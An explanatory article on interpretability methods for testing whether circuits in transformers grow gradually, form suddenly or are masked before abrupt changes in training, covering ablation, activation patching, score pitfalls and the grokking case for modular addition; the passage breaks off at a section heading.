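# Ablating and patching candidate circuits before and after an abrupt change in training

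## The question and the tools

Neural networks mostly improve gradually during training, but some abilities appear abruptly. In a well-known case, Power, Burda and colleagues (*Grokking*, 2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on division modulo 97. This is arithmetic on the whole numbers from 0 to 96, wrapping round to 0 after 96, so 1 divided by 2 is 49 (twice 49 is 98, which wraps round to 1). The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4, and trained on half of all possible equations. It answered those almost perfectly within a thousand training steps, but showed hardly any sign of generalising to the other half until about step 100,000. It needed close to a million steps to do equally well on both halves.

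By the end, the network contained machinery for working out quotients it had never seen. That machinery might have been present in some form for most of the run, or it might not have existed at step 90,000. The same question comes up at any transition, a short stretch of training in which a measured ability rises abruptly. To answer it, researchers go back to checkpoints, which are copies of the network's weights saved during training, and remove, replace or transplant the parts they think produce the ability. Most researchers still don't do this. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a model is a snapshot of a process, and complain that most work of this kind examines a single model, often at a single checkpoint.

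### Growth, construction or masking

Perhaps the responsible parts strengthen gradually while the score stays flat for a long time, and the score moves only once they are strong enough to decide the answer. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) interpret the arithmetic case this way in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They worked out the trigonometric algorithm that a transformer had learned for modular addition, followed its development through training, and divided the run into memorisation, circuit formation and a later cleanup that removes the memorising parts.

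If the circuit is newly constructed, its parts form or first connect during the transition, and there is nothing useful to find beforehand. The usual example is the induction head, a component that continues repeated patterns. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces) falls suddenly to nearly zero when these components form. This timing is fairly weak evidence for new construction, though, because a mechanism that formed slowly could also become useful at that moment.

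Under the masking account, the mechanism already worked before the change, but another computation in the network overrode it. Park, Okawa and Lee (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, intervened on the internal states of generative models trained on synthetic data and found that the models could manipulate a concept before ordinary prompts elicited the ability. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied language models that prefer the wrong one of two names for a period early in training, and found a competing computation in which some components promoted the wrong name. But the component that later corrects the error was barely active at that stage, so even this is not a pure case of masking.

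The accounts can overlap. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) emphasises interference in its summary of Nanda and colleagues' experiment, with "noise" from the memorised solution holding back a general algorithm that had arisen earlier. On this reading, gradual growth and masking occur in the same network. So it helps to ask how much of the mechanism already works at a particular checkpoint, and whether anything is interfering with it.

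An accuracy curve cannot settle this, because accuracy counts an answer as right only when the correct option outscores its rivals. A network's score for the correct option can climb from far behind to just behind without changing accuracy, and a small further rise can then increase accuracy sharply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a benchmark can make a smooth rise look abrupt if it reports how often a hidden, continuous score exceeds a threshold. The rise looks even more abrupt when answers have several parts. If an answer has twelve bits and counts only when all twelve are right, 80 per cent accuracy on each bit gives about 7 per cent on whole answers, and 98 per cent gives about 78, assuming that errors are independent. *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning* (2026) describes transformers with twelve output positions in which the average accuracy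 per position rises well before accuracy on the whole block reaches 0.8.

Thresholds do not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored checkpoints on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, using continuous measures such as the probability of the correct choice. Performance still improved only after the training loss fell below a certain level. But even when a jump in output is genuine, the internal mechanisms need not have changed at the same time or equally abruptly, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. To tell the accounts apart, an experimenter has to change something inside the network.

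### The parts of a transformer

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token's position carries a long list of numbers called the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text, and every layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream at the end is simply the initial encoding plus the sum of everything the components have written:

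final stream = initial encoding + all attention outputs + all feed-forward outputs

This additivity is convenient for experiments because a component's contribution on a given input is a definite list of numbers, which an experimenter can remove or replace with another list.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head distributes its attention over that position and the earlier ones, and writes a transformed blend of their contents. Two of its weight matrices (query and key) determine how much attention each position gets, and two others (value and output) determine what the head writes. Feed-forward layers, or MLPs (for multilayer perceptron), apply the same nonlinear transformation to each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a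 token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that is responsible for some behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the most thoroughly studied examples, the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a language model with twelve layers of twelve heads. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". On 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, and this gap, called the logit difference, is the usual measure of performance on the task.

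A model can solve the task by listing the names, removing whichever appears twice, and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that do roughly this. Some are active at the second "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. Others, active at the end of the sentence, use that signal to turn attention away from John, and the "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit did well on several checks but failed the hardest, which is a good reason to use the term "candidate circuit" for a hypothesis, still to be tested, about which components produce the behaviour.

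In ablation, the simplest test, the experimenter removes a component's contribution and measures what the network can no longer do. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a constant, which zeroing also removes. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on a different input.

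The choice of replacement can change the result of an ablation. Wang and colleagues averaged over the same sentence templates filled with three different names, so the average kept the grammar but lost the repetition. If they had averaged over the original prompts, where one name always appears twice, the average would have kept the repetition, and a head that signals it could have looked unimportant. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-tested this circuit and others from the literature and found that scores for how well a circuit reproduces the whole model's behaviour are highly sensitive to small changes in ablation method. They conclude that the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform.

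### One patching run, step by step

Activation patching is more selective. An activation is whatever numbers a part of the network produces while processing one input, and patching overwrites it with the activation from another run. Dahiya and Blondin did this with Mary-and-John prompts in the finished version of Pythia-160M, an open language model with 160 million parameters. For the example sentence the procedure goes like this:

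1. Run the model on a source sentence in which "Alice" replaces the second "John", so that it is Alice who gives the drink. Save the residual stream at the position of "Alice" in layers 3 to 5.
2. Run the model on the original sentence and record the logit difference, Mary minus John. Averaged over many prompts, it was +3.79.
3. Run the original sentence again. At layers 3 to 5, overwrite the stream at the second "John" with the saved numbers, and let the rest of the computation proceed as normal.
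4. Record the logit difference again. The average was now −0.33, a slight preference for the wrong name.

The input tokens are the same in steps 2 and 3, so the collapse comes from the overwritten activations alone. The finished model evidently depends on what its stream holds at the second "John". But a patch both deletes the old content and brings in new content. To check which of these did the damage, Dahiya and Blondin inserted random numbers of the same overall size and got −0.34. Losing the original information did the damage, and the presence of Alice hardly mattered.

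The source sentence differs by only one word because any sentence activates many circuits, and most of those active here do the same thing whichever name is repeated. As the LessWrong post *how to think about activation patching* explains, swapping activations between two nearly identical prompts leaves the shared circuits undisturbed and isolates the one that handles the difference. The changed word therefore has to suit the circuit under study. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares several changes for this task. Replacing the second "John" with "Alice" removes the repetition, so it finds components that respond to whether any name repeats. Replacing it with "Mary" keeps a repetition but changes the correct answer to "John", so it finds components that track the indirect object's identity and position.

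### Breaking a run and restoring one

Dahiya and Blondin's patch disrupted a run that was giving the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the reverse, in which the experimenter tries to repair a run that is giving the wrong answer. They save the activations from the clean sentence, then run a corrupted one in which "Mary" replaces the second "John". They then repeat the corrupted run with a single clean activation restored. If Mary's lead over John returns, that activation was enough to restore it.

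They recommend swapping names in this way over the older practice of adding random noise to the input, because noise can push the network into states that ordinary text never produces. They also prefer measuring logit difference to measuring probability, partly because components that hurt performance may not show up in probability. This matters for masking, where the goal is to find the harmful component.

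Breaking a run, like ablation, tests necessity, which is how much of the behaviour disappears when a component loses its normal output. Restoring a run tests sufficiency, which is how much of the behaviour returns when the experimenter swaps in a component's activation. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither implies the other. For example, suppose that component C works only if A and B both work. Breaking A stops C, so A looks necessary, but restoring A alone in a corrupted run has no effect because B is still corrupted. If C instead needs only one of the two, breaking A makes no difference, but restoring A is enough.

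Both arrangements occur in real transformers. GPT-2 small has "backup" name movers, which take over the copying only when an experimenter ablates the regular ones, so a small loss after ablation does not prove that the ablated head was doing nothing. Restoring an activation can also mislead, because an activation from a late layer already reflects what earlier layers computed in the run it came from. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize": a head carries "Nobel" across to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the pair. Restoring only the neuron's output brings back "Prize", even though the clean run needed the head to produce that output. The same caution applies when the activation comes from a later checkpoint.

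### Grokking and the formation of induction heads

Power and colleagues used the term grokking for what happened in their division network, which generalised long after it had memorised its training data. Grokking typically occurs when the training set is barely large enough for the network to generalise at all. With more data, accuracy on the training equations and accuracy on the unseen ones rise closer together. Near the minimum, the delay is very sensitive to the amount of data. On a task about combining permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30 per cent of the equations in the training set, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. Grokking suits circuit experiments because the problems are small enough for researchers to work out the learned algorithm in full. However, these experiments are far removed from ordinary language models.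 Barez and colleagues note that grokking appears almost exclusively in closed problems like these, and that its quantitative results may not carry over to large-scale training.

Induction heads, by contrast, form in ordinary language models, early in training. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the logit of "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines these heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases don't help. The head must attend to the token that came after the earlier occurrence and raise that token's logit.

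The mechanism requires two heads in different layers. At each position, the earlier head writes information about the preceding token. At the second "cat", the induction head can then attend to "sat", because the token before "sat" was "cat". It cannot find that position without the earlier head's output, so the circuit needs both heads to function.

Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads appear within a narrow window of training in language models of every size they studied, except those with only one layer. In-context learning, the ability to predict later tokens better by drawing on earlier ones, improved sharply in the same window. The overall training loss showed only a small bump.

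## What each result would show

To choose between gradual growth, new construction and masking, an experimenter has to know in advance which results would support which account. The useful experiments are ablating the circuit before the transition, ablating it afterwards, removing whatever competes with it, and moving mature components back into an earlier checkpoint. There are two ways to move a component back. In a parameter transplant, the experimenter copies the component's weights from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, which tests what the component itself has learned, since it computes with whatever inputs the earlier network supplies. In an activation graft, the experimenter inserts the output that the component produced in the later network, so the result also depends on everything that fed into the component there.

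### An invented example

The following network is made up, and much simpler than any real one. On every prompt, its logit difference, or margin, is

margin = 8ab − c

Here a and b are the strengths of steps A and B in a circuit, and c is the strength of a competing computation that favours the wrong answer. The formula multiplies a by b because step B uses step A's output, as an induction head uses the output of the earlier head. If either strength is zero, the circuit contributes nothing. After the transition, a and b are both 0.8 and c is 2. The circuit contributes 8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 5.12 and the competing computation subtracts 2, so the margin is +3.12 and the network answers correctly.

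Before the transition, the model answers wrongly, which could have three explanations. If the circuit was growing gradually, the strengths a and b might both have been 0.3, giving a margin of 0.72 − 2 = −1.28. If the circuit was incomplete, step A might have had a strength of 0.3 while step B did not exist, so the margin was −2, all from the competitor. If the circuit was masked, both steps already had a strength of 0.8, but the competitor was at 6, so the margin was −0.88. The table gives the effect of each experiment on the margin.

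| Experiment | Gradual growth | New construction | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier state | a = b = 0.3, c = 2 | a = 0.3, b = 0, c = 2 | a = b = 0.8, c = 6 |
| Margin with no intervention | −1.28 | −2 | −0.88 |
| Ablate the circuit before the transition | falls by 0.72 | no change | falls by 5.12 |
| Ablate the circuit after the transition | falls by 5.12 | falls by 5.12 | falls by 5.12 |
| Remove the competitor before the transition | rises by 2, to +0.72 | rises by 2, to 0 | rises by 6, to +5.12 |
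| Transplant mature step A | rises by 1.20, to −0.08 | no change | no change |
| Transplant mature step B | rises by 1.20, to −0.08 | rises by 1.92, to −0.08 | no change |
| Transplant both steps | rises by 4.40, to +3.12 | rises by 5.12, to +3.12 | no change |

Ablation before the transition best distinguishes the accounts, because the loss it causes equals the circuit's contribution at that time. Ablation after the transition causes a loss of 5.12 regardless of what happened earlier, so it can confirm that the finished network depends on the circuit but provides no evidence about the circuit's history.

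Transplanting step A does nothing under either new construction, where step B is missing, or masking, where step A is already mature, so the result means little without an ablation. Transplanting step B into the incomplete circuit is more revealing. It adds 1.92 because step B can use the 0.3 that step A was already supplying, whereas ablation had given no sign that step A existed. If both steps had been missing, neither transplant alone would have changed anything, so it is worth transplanting them together as well as separately.

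Removing the competitor produces correct answers under both masking and gradual growth, because even the +0.72 margin left under gradual growth is enough. The two can be distinguished by comparing the remaining margin with the 5.12 that the mature circuit contributes. Dahiya and Blondin ran a version of this experiment on a real model, Pythia-160M, at the checkpoint where it most favoured the wrong name. Neutralising a set of heads that copy that name raised the logit difference by 0.804. The logit difference rose by about 4.5 over the rest of training, so a fully formed circuit hidden behind those heads should have produced a much larger increase, unless other components were also masking it.

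Real networks can also fall between the cases in the columns. With a = b = 0.6 and c = 4, the margin is −1.12 and ablation lowers it by 2.88, a little over half the mature figure. The later improvement comes partly from a stronger circuit and partly from a weaker competitor.

### Floor effects

In all three early states, the network gets every prompt wrong, so its accuracy is zero and no ablation can lower it. Masking reduces the margin from −0.88 to −6, but accuracy stays at zero. Accuracy can also miss gains. Transplanting step A into the growing circuit raises the margin from −1.28 to −0.08, which closes nearly the whole gap, but every answer is still wrong. Detecting these effects requires a continuous score such as the margin.

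Li and Subramani (2026) ran into this problem in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* with OLMo-2-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. They measured necessity at checkpoints throughout pretraining by ablating circuits and recording the loss in accuracy. Removing almost any part of a network does some harm, so they compared this loss with the loss from ablating the same number and types of components, chosen at random. But the model's accuracy was around chance for most of training, and they found the resulting scores hard to interpret.

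Accuracy also has a ceiling, near which it can hide a component's effect. In the fully trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, Dahiya and Blondin ablated the head that does most to suppress the wrong name. The logit difference fell by 1.59, yet the model still preferred the right name on 99 per cent of prompts. Between floor and ceiling, accuracy can overstate one component's importance. Heimersheim and Nanda note that when many components contribute, the one that happens to push the answer over the threshold can look like the only one that matters.

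Probability is continuous, but it is a poor measure for comparing checkpoints. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component adding 2 to a logit might raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. That starting probability changes during a transition, so a component could add the same amount to the logit throughout and still appear to become important. Even within a single model, the choice between probability and logit difference can change where the important computation appears to happen. When Zhang and Nanda patched feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL during a fact-recall task, the last token of the subject accounted for more of the effect when they measured probability than when they measured logit difference.

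Logit difference can be misleading, especially before a transition. A patch that breaks the network tends to even out its scores. If the network strongly favoured the wrong answer before the patch, this raises the logit difference, and the damage can look like the removal of a competitor. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the scores of the individual answers. Dahiya and Blondin used a stricter measure, the correct name's logit minus the higher of the logits for the repeated name and an unrelated name. Neutralising the copying heads improved the ordinary logit difference at the low points of all four models they tested. The stricter measure also improved in all four, but the change was clearly distinguishable from zero in only two.

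### Scores that divide by the model's own preference

Researchers often convert a raw effect into a percentage of the model's normal performance. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, give clear formulas for doing so. Their task is subject-verb agreement, with pairs of sentences such as "The key to the cabinet", which calls for "is", and "The keys to the cabinet", which calls for "are". One sentence in each pair serves as the base and the other as the source. The agreement gap, G, is the log probability of the verb that suits the base minus the log probability of the verb that suits the source, averaged over many pairs. (For two candidate words at the same position, this is the same number as the logit difference.) A competent model has a positive gap on base sentences and a negative gap on source sentences. The scores for a candidate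 component are:

necessity = (G on base − G on base with the component ablated) / G on base

sufficiency = (G on base − G on base with the component's source activation swapped in) / (G on base − G on source)

A necessity of 100 per cent means that ablation removes the preference entirely. A sufficiency of 100 per cent means that swapping the component's activation shifts the preference as much as swapping the subject does. In the finished Pythia-1B, the gap was +3.48 on base sentences and −3.48 on source sentences. Ablating the candidate circuit reduced the base-sentence gap to +0.76, so necessity was 2.72 / 3.48, or 78 per cent. Swapping in the source activations moved the base-sentence gap to −2.29, so sufficiency was 5.77 / 6.96, or 83 per cent.

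These scores work well when the model has a strong preference, but before a transition it may have hardly any, which makes the denominator close to zero. If ablation lowers the gap from 0.10 to 0.05 at an early checkpoint and from 3.50 to 1.75 at a late one, necessity is 50 per cent both times, though the second drop is 35 times as large. The early score is also much less certain. If the gap of 0.10 is off by 0.05 either way and the measured drop stays the same, necessity could be from 33 to 100 per cent. The same error in the gap of 3.50 changes the score by less than one percentage point.

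When the gap is negative, the necessity score changes sign. In the invented network, the growing circuit has a necessity of 0.72 / −1.28, or −56 per cent, and the masked circuit has −582 per cent, even though both push towards the right answer. The competitor scores +156 per cent in the growing network and +682 per cent in the masked one. Its scores are positive because it is necessary for the network's preference for the wrong answer. Anyone using a table of necessity scores to find the source of the ability would therefore pick the competitor by mistake.

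Yao and colleagues' models show how a gap near zero can arise. At steps 256 and 512, the models always preferred the singular verb, whatever the subject. Accuracy was below 2 per cent, because a pair counted as correct only if the model got both sentences right. The test set contained equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, so a constant preference for "is" would help on half the sentences and hurt on the other half, and the average gap should be near zero even if the preference on each sentence is strong. When ranking attention heads, Yao and colleagues left out the earliest checkpoints because dividing by a gap near zero "is unstable". That was reasonable for their purposes, but those checkpoints are the most important for studying what came before a transition.

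Some researchers have tried to repair the formula instead. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) studies the Mary-and-John task in a language model that is not a transformer. It replaces a denominator of exactly zero with 1 and otherwise uses the denominator's absolute value. A higher score then always means movement towards the right answer, but a very small denominator still inflates the result.

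The problem persists after training, because even a competent model has a logit difference near zero on some prompts. Miller and colleagues examined the score that Wang and colleagues had used for their circuit in GPT-2 small, which is the logit difference with everything outside the circuit ablated, as a percentage of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts and then divided, and got 87 per cent. Dividing for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher figures, and a few individual prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of per cent.

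The simplest remedy is to report the raw effects and the gap next to every percentage, as Yao and colleagues do for their final circuit. The percentages are still useful because logits can grow in overall scale during training, so a raw loss of 0.7 may mean more early on than later. But where the gap is close to zero or negative, only the raw numbers are safe to interpret.

### The choice of replacement value

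The size of an effect also depends on what the experimenter substitutes for a component's output. A head's output on any prompt is its average over a set of reference prompts plus a deviation specific to that prompt. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains that zero ablation removes both parts, whereas mean ablation removes the deviation and keeps the average. Resample ablation also keeps the average, but replaces the deviation with one from another prompt.

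The choice of ablation method can determine whether a connection counts as part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a program, so they knew exactly what algorithm it followed. At each position in a string, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One attention head uses only the position of each character, which never varies between strings. Resampling replaces this position information with an identical copy, so the output doesn't change and the connection looks dispensable, whereas zeroing removes the information and makes the connection look essential. Miller and colleagues conclude that the researcher has to decide whether working out positions is part of the task. For the Mary-and-John task, they suggest zero ablation for a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, and mean ablation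 for one that only chooses between names.

The difference between mean and zero ablation also affects the search for a masking computation. Suppose a component pushes towards "is" by the same amount on every prompt, which would fit the behaviour of Yao and colleagues' models at step 512. Mean ablation would preserve that push, because it is part of the average, so an experimenter could ablate the component and see no change. Zero ablation would remove the push and so reveal its effect.

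But zero ablation can also make a circuit look better than it is. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) identified the components behind individual predictions in a model built like GPT-2 small, then tested them in two ways.

| Test | Zero | Mean | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the identified components: share of predictions that change | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Keep only those components and replace everything else: share of predictions that survive | 33% | 5% | 3% |

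The replacement value barely affects the ablation results but strongly affects the keep-only results. Oskin attributes this to most of the model's output lowering the predicted token's score, so zeroing everything outside the circuit also removes what was lowering it. At an early checkpoint this would be seriously misleading. In the invented network, keeping only the circuit and zeroing the rest gives a score of +5.12 for the masked version and +0.72 for the growing one, so both give the right answer even though neither does when intact.

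Resampling has a different risk. Like any patch from another prompt, it can bring in a new name, which might itself cause an apparent improvement. Dahiya and Blondin avoided this by averaging each copying head's output over many prompts without a repeated name, with the names in both orders. For the head that suppresses the wrong name in the finished model, they instead averaged over all the prompts and token positions of each sentence template, so "mean ablation" can refer to two different experiments in one paper.

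Mean ablation can also mislead. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out that if prompts differ in length and the experimenter averages each position separately, the mean at the final position of the longest prompt is that prompt's own activation, so ablation removes nothing there. Miller and colleagues also found that the score for the GPT-2 circuit rose steadily as they added more reference prompts.

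When an experiment covers several checkpoints, the experimenter also has to recompute the mean at each one, using the same set of reference prompts throughout. Suppose a head adds 0.2 to the margin on average at an early checkpoint and 1.5 at a late one. Replacing its early output with the late average would raise the margin by about 1.3, so the ablation would appear to help. It would in effect be an unintended activation graft. Later components in the early network have also adapted to the early average, so an unfamiliar one could disrupt them much as zeros do.

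Comparisons between the intact and the altered model at a single checkpoint should use the same random replacements in both. Otherwise, differences between random draws could look like differences between the models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which looks for heads that take over when others fail, draws any random replacement once per head and reuses it in both models.

The choice of replacement value does not always change the conclusion. Li and Subramani used zero ablation for their main results and reached the same conclusions when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation. But at a checkpoint where effects are small and the network may be relying on a constant bias, it makes sense to try at least two replacement values before trusting the result from either.

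### Inferences that fail

A large drop in performance after ablation does not show that the components are specific to the task. Li and Subramani found that ablating a task's own circuit of attention heads and feed-forward layers lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits when they used one method to find the circuits, and by 5.4 points more when they used another. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same feed-forward layers. A severe drop at an early checkpoint may likewise mean that the ablation removed something the whole network relies on, which is easy to check by testing the ablated network on an unrelated task.

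Finding different components at two checkpoints does not prove that the network uses two different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five fully trained Pythia models, varying only how common the prompt tokens were. The circuits looked different for rare and common tokens, but connections found with one kind of token generally worked for the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most token groups recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance. Even repeated searches with the same kind of token gave different circuits, so some of the apparent change between checkpoints could come from the search method.

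An ablation that has no effect does not show that there was no circuit. In the incomplete version of the invented network, step A was present at a strength of 0.3, but ablating it had no effect because step B was not there to use it. Even the fully mature masked circuit appears to do nothing if the experimenter measures accuracy. Ablation may also have no effect because a backup component makes up for the loss, mean ablation preserves the part that matters, or other components perform the function at that stage of training.

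Running the test in both directions rules out some of these possibilities. Breaking a component in a clean run can miss one that has a substitute, and restoring a component in a corrupted run can miss one that needs a partner. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third arrangement, in which a later component just sums its inputs, and shows that either test finds those inputs. A component that shows up only on restoration therefore probably has a substitute.

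Before a transition, there may be no correct run from which to restore activations. The experimenter can still swap activations between two prompts and measure how far the margin moves, or patch in activations from a later checkpoint. A null result is convincing only if the margin also stays the same when the experimenter ablates all the candidate components together, swaps their activations between prompts, and removes the likely competitors. Even then, it applies only to those components on those prompts.

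## Ablating the circuit for modular addition during grokking

Modular addition is the best-understood case of ablation across a transition, because Nanda and colleagues worked out the finished network's algorithm before they looked for it at earlier checkpoints. Their network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and a feed-forward layer of 512 neurons. They trained it to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

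Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. The network processed all its training pairs at once, so each epoch was a single update of the weights. Weight decay, set to 1, shrank every weight slightly at each update, so weights stayed large only if they kept reducing the loss. The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but it did badly on unseen pairs until around epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent.

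### How the network adds

The network represents numbers as positions on a circle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Adding 113 to a number turns the angle through exactly k full circles, so 130 and 17 share a position. The network can therefore add two numbers modulo 113 by adding their angles.

The embedding, which converts each input symbol into a list of numbers, supplies the cosine and sine of wa and wb. The attention and feed-forward layers multiply these together and combine the products using two standard identities:

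cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

At this point the network has the angle of the sum, but it still has to name a number. It scores each candidate answer c using a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the output weights can store, so this last step is a weighted sum. The result is 1 when c is the right answer, meaning that a + b − c is zero or a multiple of 113, and lower for every other c.

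The difference can be tiny, though. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998. The network increases the difference by adding the scores from several frequencies. In the main run it used five (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies. At k = 35, the answer that is off by 8 scores −0.990. If all five frequencies had equal weight, the right answer would total 5 and that wrong answer about 1.4.

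Measurements inside the network fit this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95 per cent of the variance in the logits, and for 433 of the 512 neurons a single frequency explains more than 85 per cent of the variance in activation. Four more runs with different random initial weights learned the same algorithm but used only three or four key frequencies each, and these frequencies varied from run to run. So the candidate circuit here is a set of frequencies, and anyone repeating the experiment has to identify them again for each run.

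### Removing frequencies from the logits

For each candidate answer, the network's logits form a 113-by-113 table, with one entry for each pair of inputs. A Fourier transform rewrites each table as a sum of waves. The experimenter sets some of the waves to zero, converts the result back into logits and measures the loss.

This is a zero ablation applied after the network has finished computing, so no later component can make up for the loss in the way that the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. The test measures how much a frequency contributes to the answer, but it does not identify the heads or neurons that produced that contribution.

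In the finished network, removing any one of the key frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70 per cent. In the four additional runs, removing all the key frequencies raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to between 6.5 and 11. Giving all 113 answers equal probability yields a loss of 4.7, so without these frequencies the networks gave high probability to wrong answers.

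*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tests whether removing any handful of frequencies would do similar damage in networks that add modulo 31. The experimenters kept or removed either the strongest input frequencies or the same number chosen at random, averaging the random results over 20 draws per network. The networks relied on a small set of frequencies.

To follow the circuit through training, Nanda and colleagues turned these ablations into two measures that they could compute at any checkpoint:

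- Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain. More exactly, they keep the terms in cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at those frequencies, along with a constant.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when they remove the key frequencies and keep everything else.

Excluded loss can separate the general solution from memorisation because the general solution is concentrated in waves of a few frequencies. Removing those frequencies destroys it. A memorised list of answers to 3,830 particular pairs has no such regularity and is spread thinly over thousands of waves, so deleting a few of them should hardly affect it. If a network has only memorised, its excluded loss should stay close to its ordinary training loss.

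Measuring on the training pairs also avoids the floor effect, because the network gets those pairs right from early on. Ablation then tests which of the two solutions is producing the right answers.

### What happened before the jump

These measures distinguish the three phases that Nanda and colleagues identified in the main run.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
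|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls along with training loss | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The main evidence for gradual growth comes from comparing two curves in the middle phase. Excluded loss measures how well the network does without the key frequencies, so its rise shows only that the memorised solution was getting weaker. Ordinary training loss stayed flat over the same 8,000 epochs, so something must have made up for that weakening. Excluded loss leaves out only the key frequencies, so they must have been responsible. The network was coming to rely on them instead of the memorised solution for its training pairs, without any visible change in its answers.

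This counts against the circuit forming at the moment of the jump. It also counts against an earlier suggestion that grokking is a random walk among solutions that fit the training data, which continues until the network reaches one that generalizes. A random walk should not make steady progress in the same direction for thousands of epochs beforehand.

The jump in accuracy on unseen pairs came during cleanup, when the general solution already accounted for much of the network's performance on the training pairs. On unseen pairs, what remained of the memorised solution added arbitrary amounts to the scores of wrong answers. The sum of the squared weights dropped sharply in this phase, and Nanda and colleagues infer that weight decay was removing the memorised solution now that the network had a general one that needed smaller weights. Part of the improvement therefore came from removing the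 memorised solution, which had been masking the general one.

The circuit was still getting stronger during cleanup while the interference from the memorised answers faded, so masking alone doesn't explain the jump. Restricting the logits to the key frequencies removes that interference, much like the similar experiment in the invented network. If a mature circuit had been hidden behind the memorised answers, the restricted loss would already have reached its final value by epoch 9,400, but it kept falling during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues don't quantify how much each change contributed to the jump.

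They also plotted restricted accuracy, which keeps only the key frequencies, and took its early rise as a sign that the network could generalise before it had removed the noise. But restricted accuracy can also be high when a model has only memorised. Imagine a lookup table that gives the right answer a logit of 10 on every training pair and sets all other logits to 0. The Fourier transform runs over all 12,769 pairs, including the training pairs, so the key frequencies pick up a faint average of the memorised answers and spread it over every pair with the same sum. If the training pairs cover all the sums equally, the right answer ends up with a logit of about 0.27 on unseen pairs, higher than any other answer. Restricted accuracy would then be perfect, even though the table had learned nothing general. The restricted loss would be about 4.5, still close to the 4.7 of random guessing, so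 memorisation distorts it much less.

Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions), the network never generalised. Its excluded loss didn't rise either, which suggests that the circuit did not form. So weight decay seems to have helped build the circuit as well as remove the memorised solution. Here too, more data removed the delay, and the network generalised immediately when trained on at least 60 per cent of the pairs.

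It is less clear why a circuit that grows steadily would then speed up. Nanda and colleagues speculate that each part of a circuit becomes more useful as the others improve, which increases the pressure on all of them to improve. The product 8ab in the invented network behaves this way.

### Frequencies chosen in hindsight

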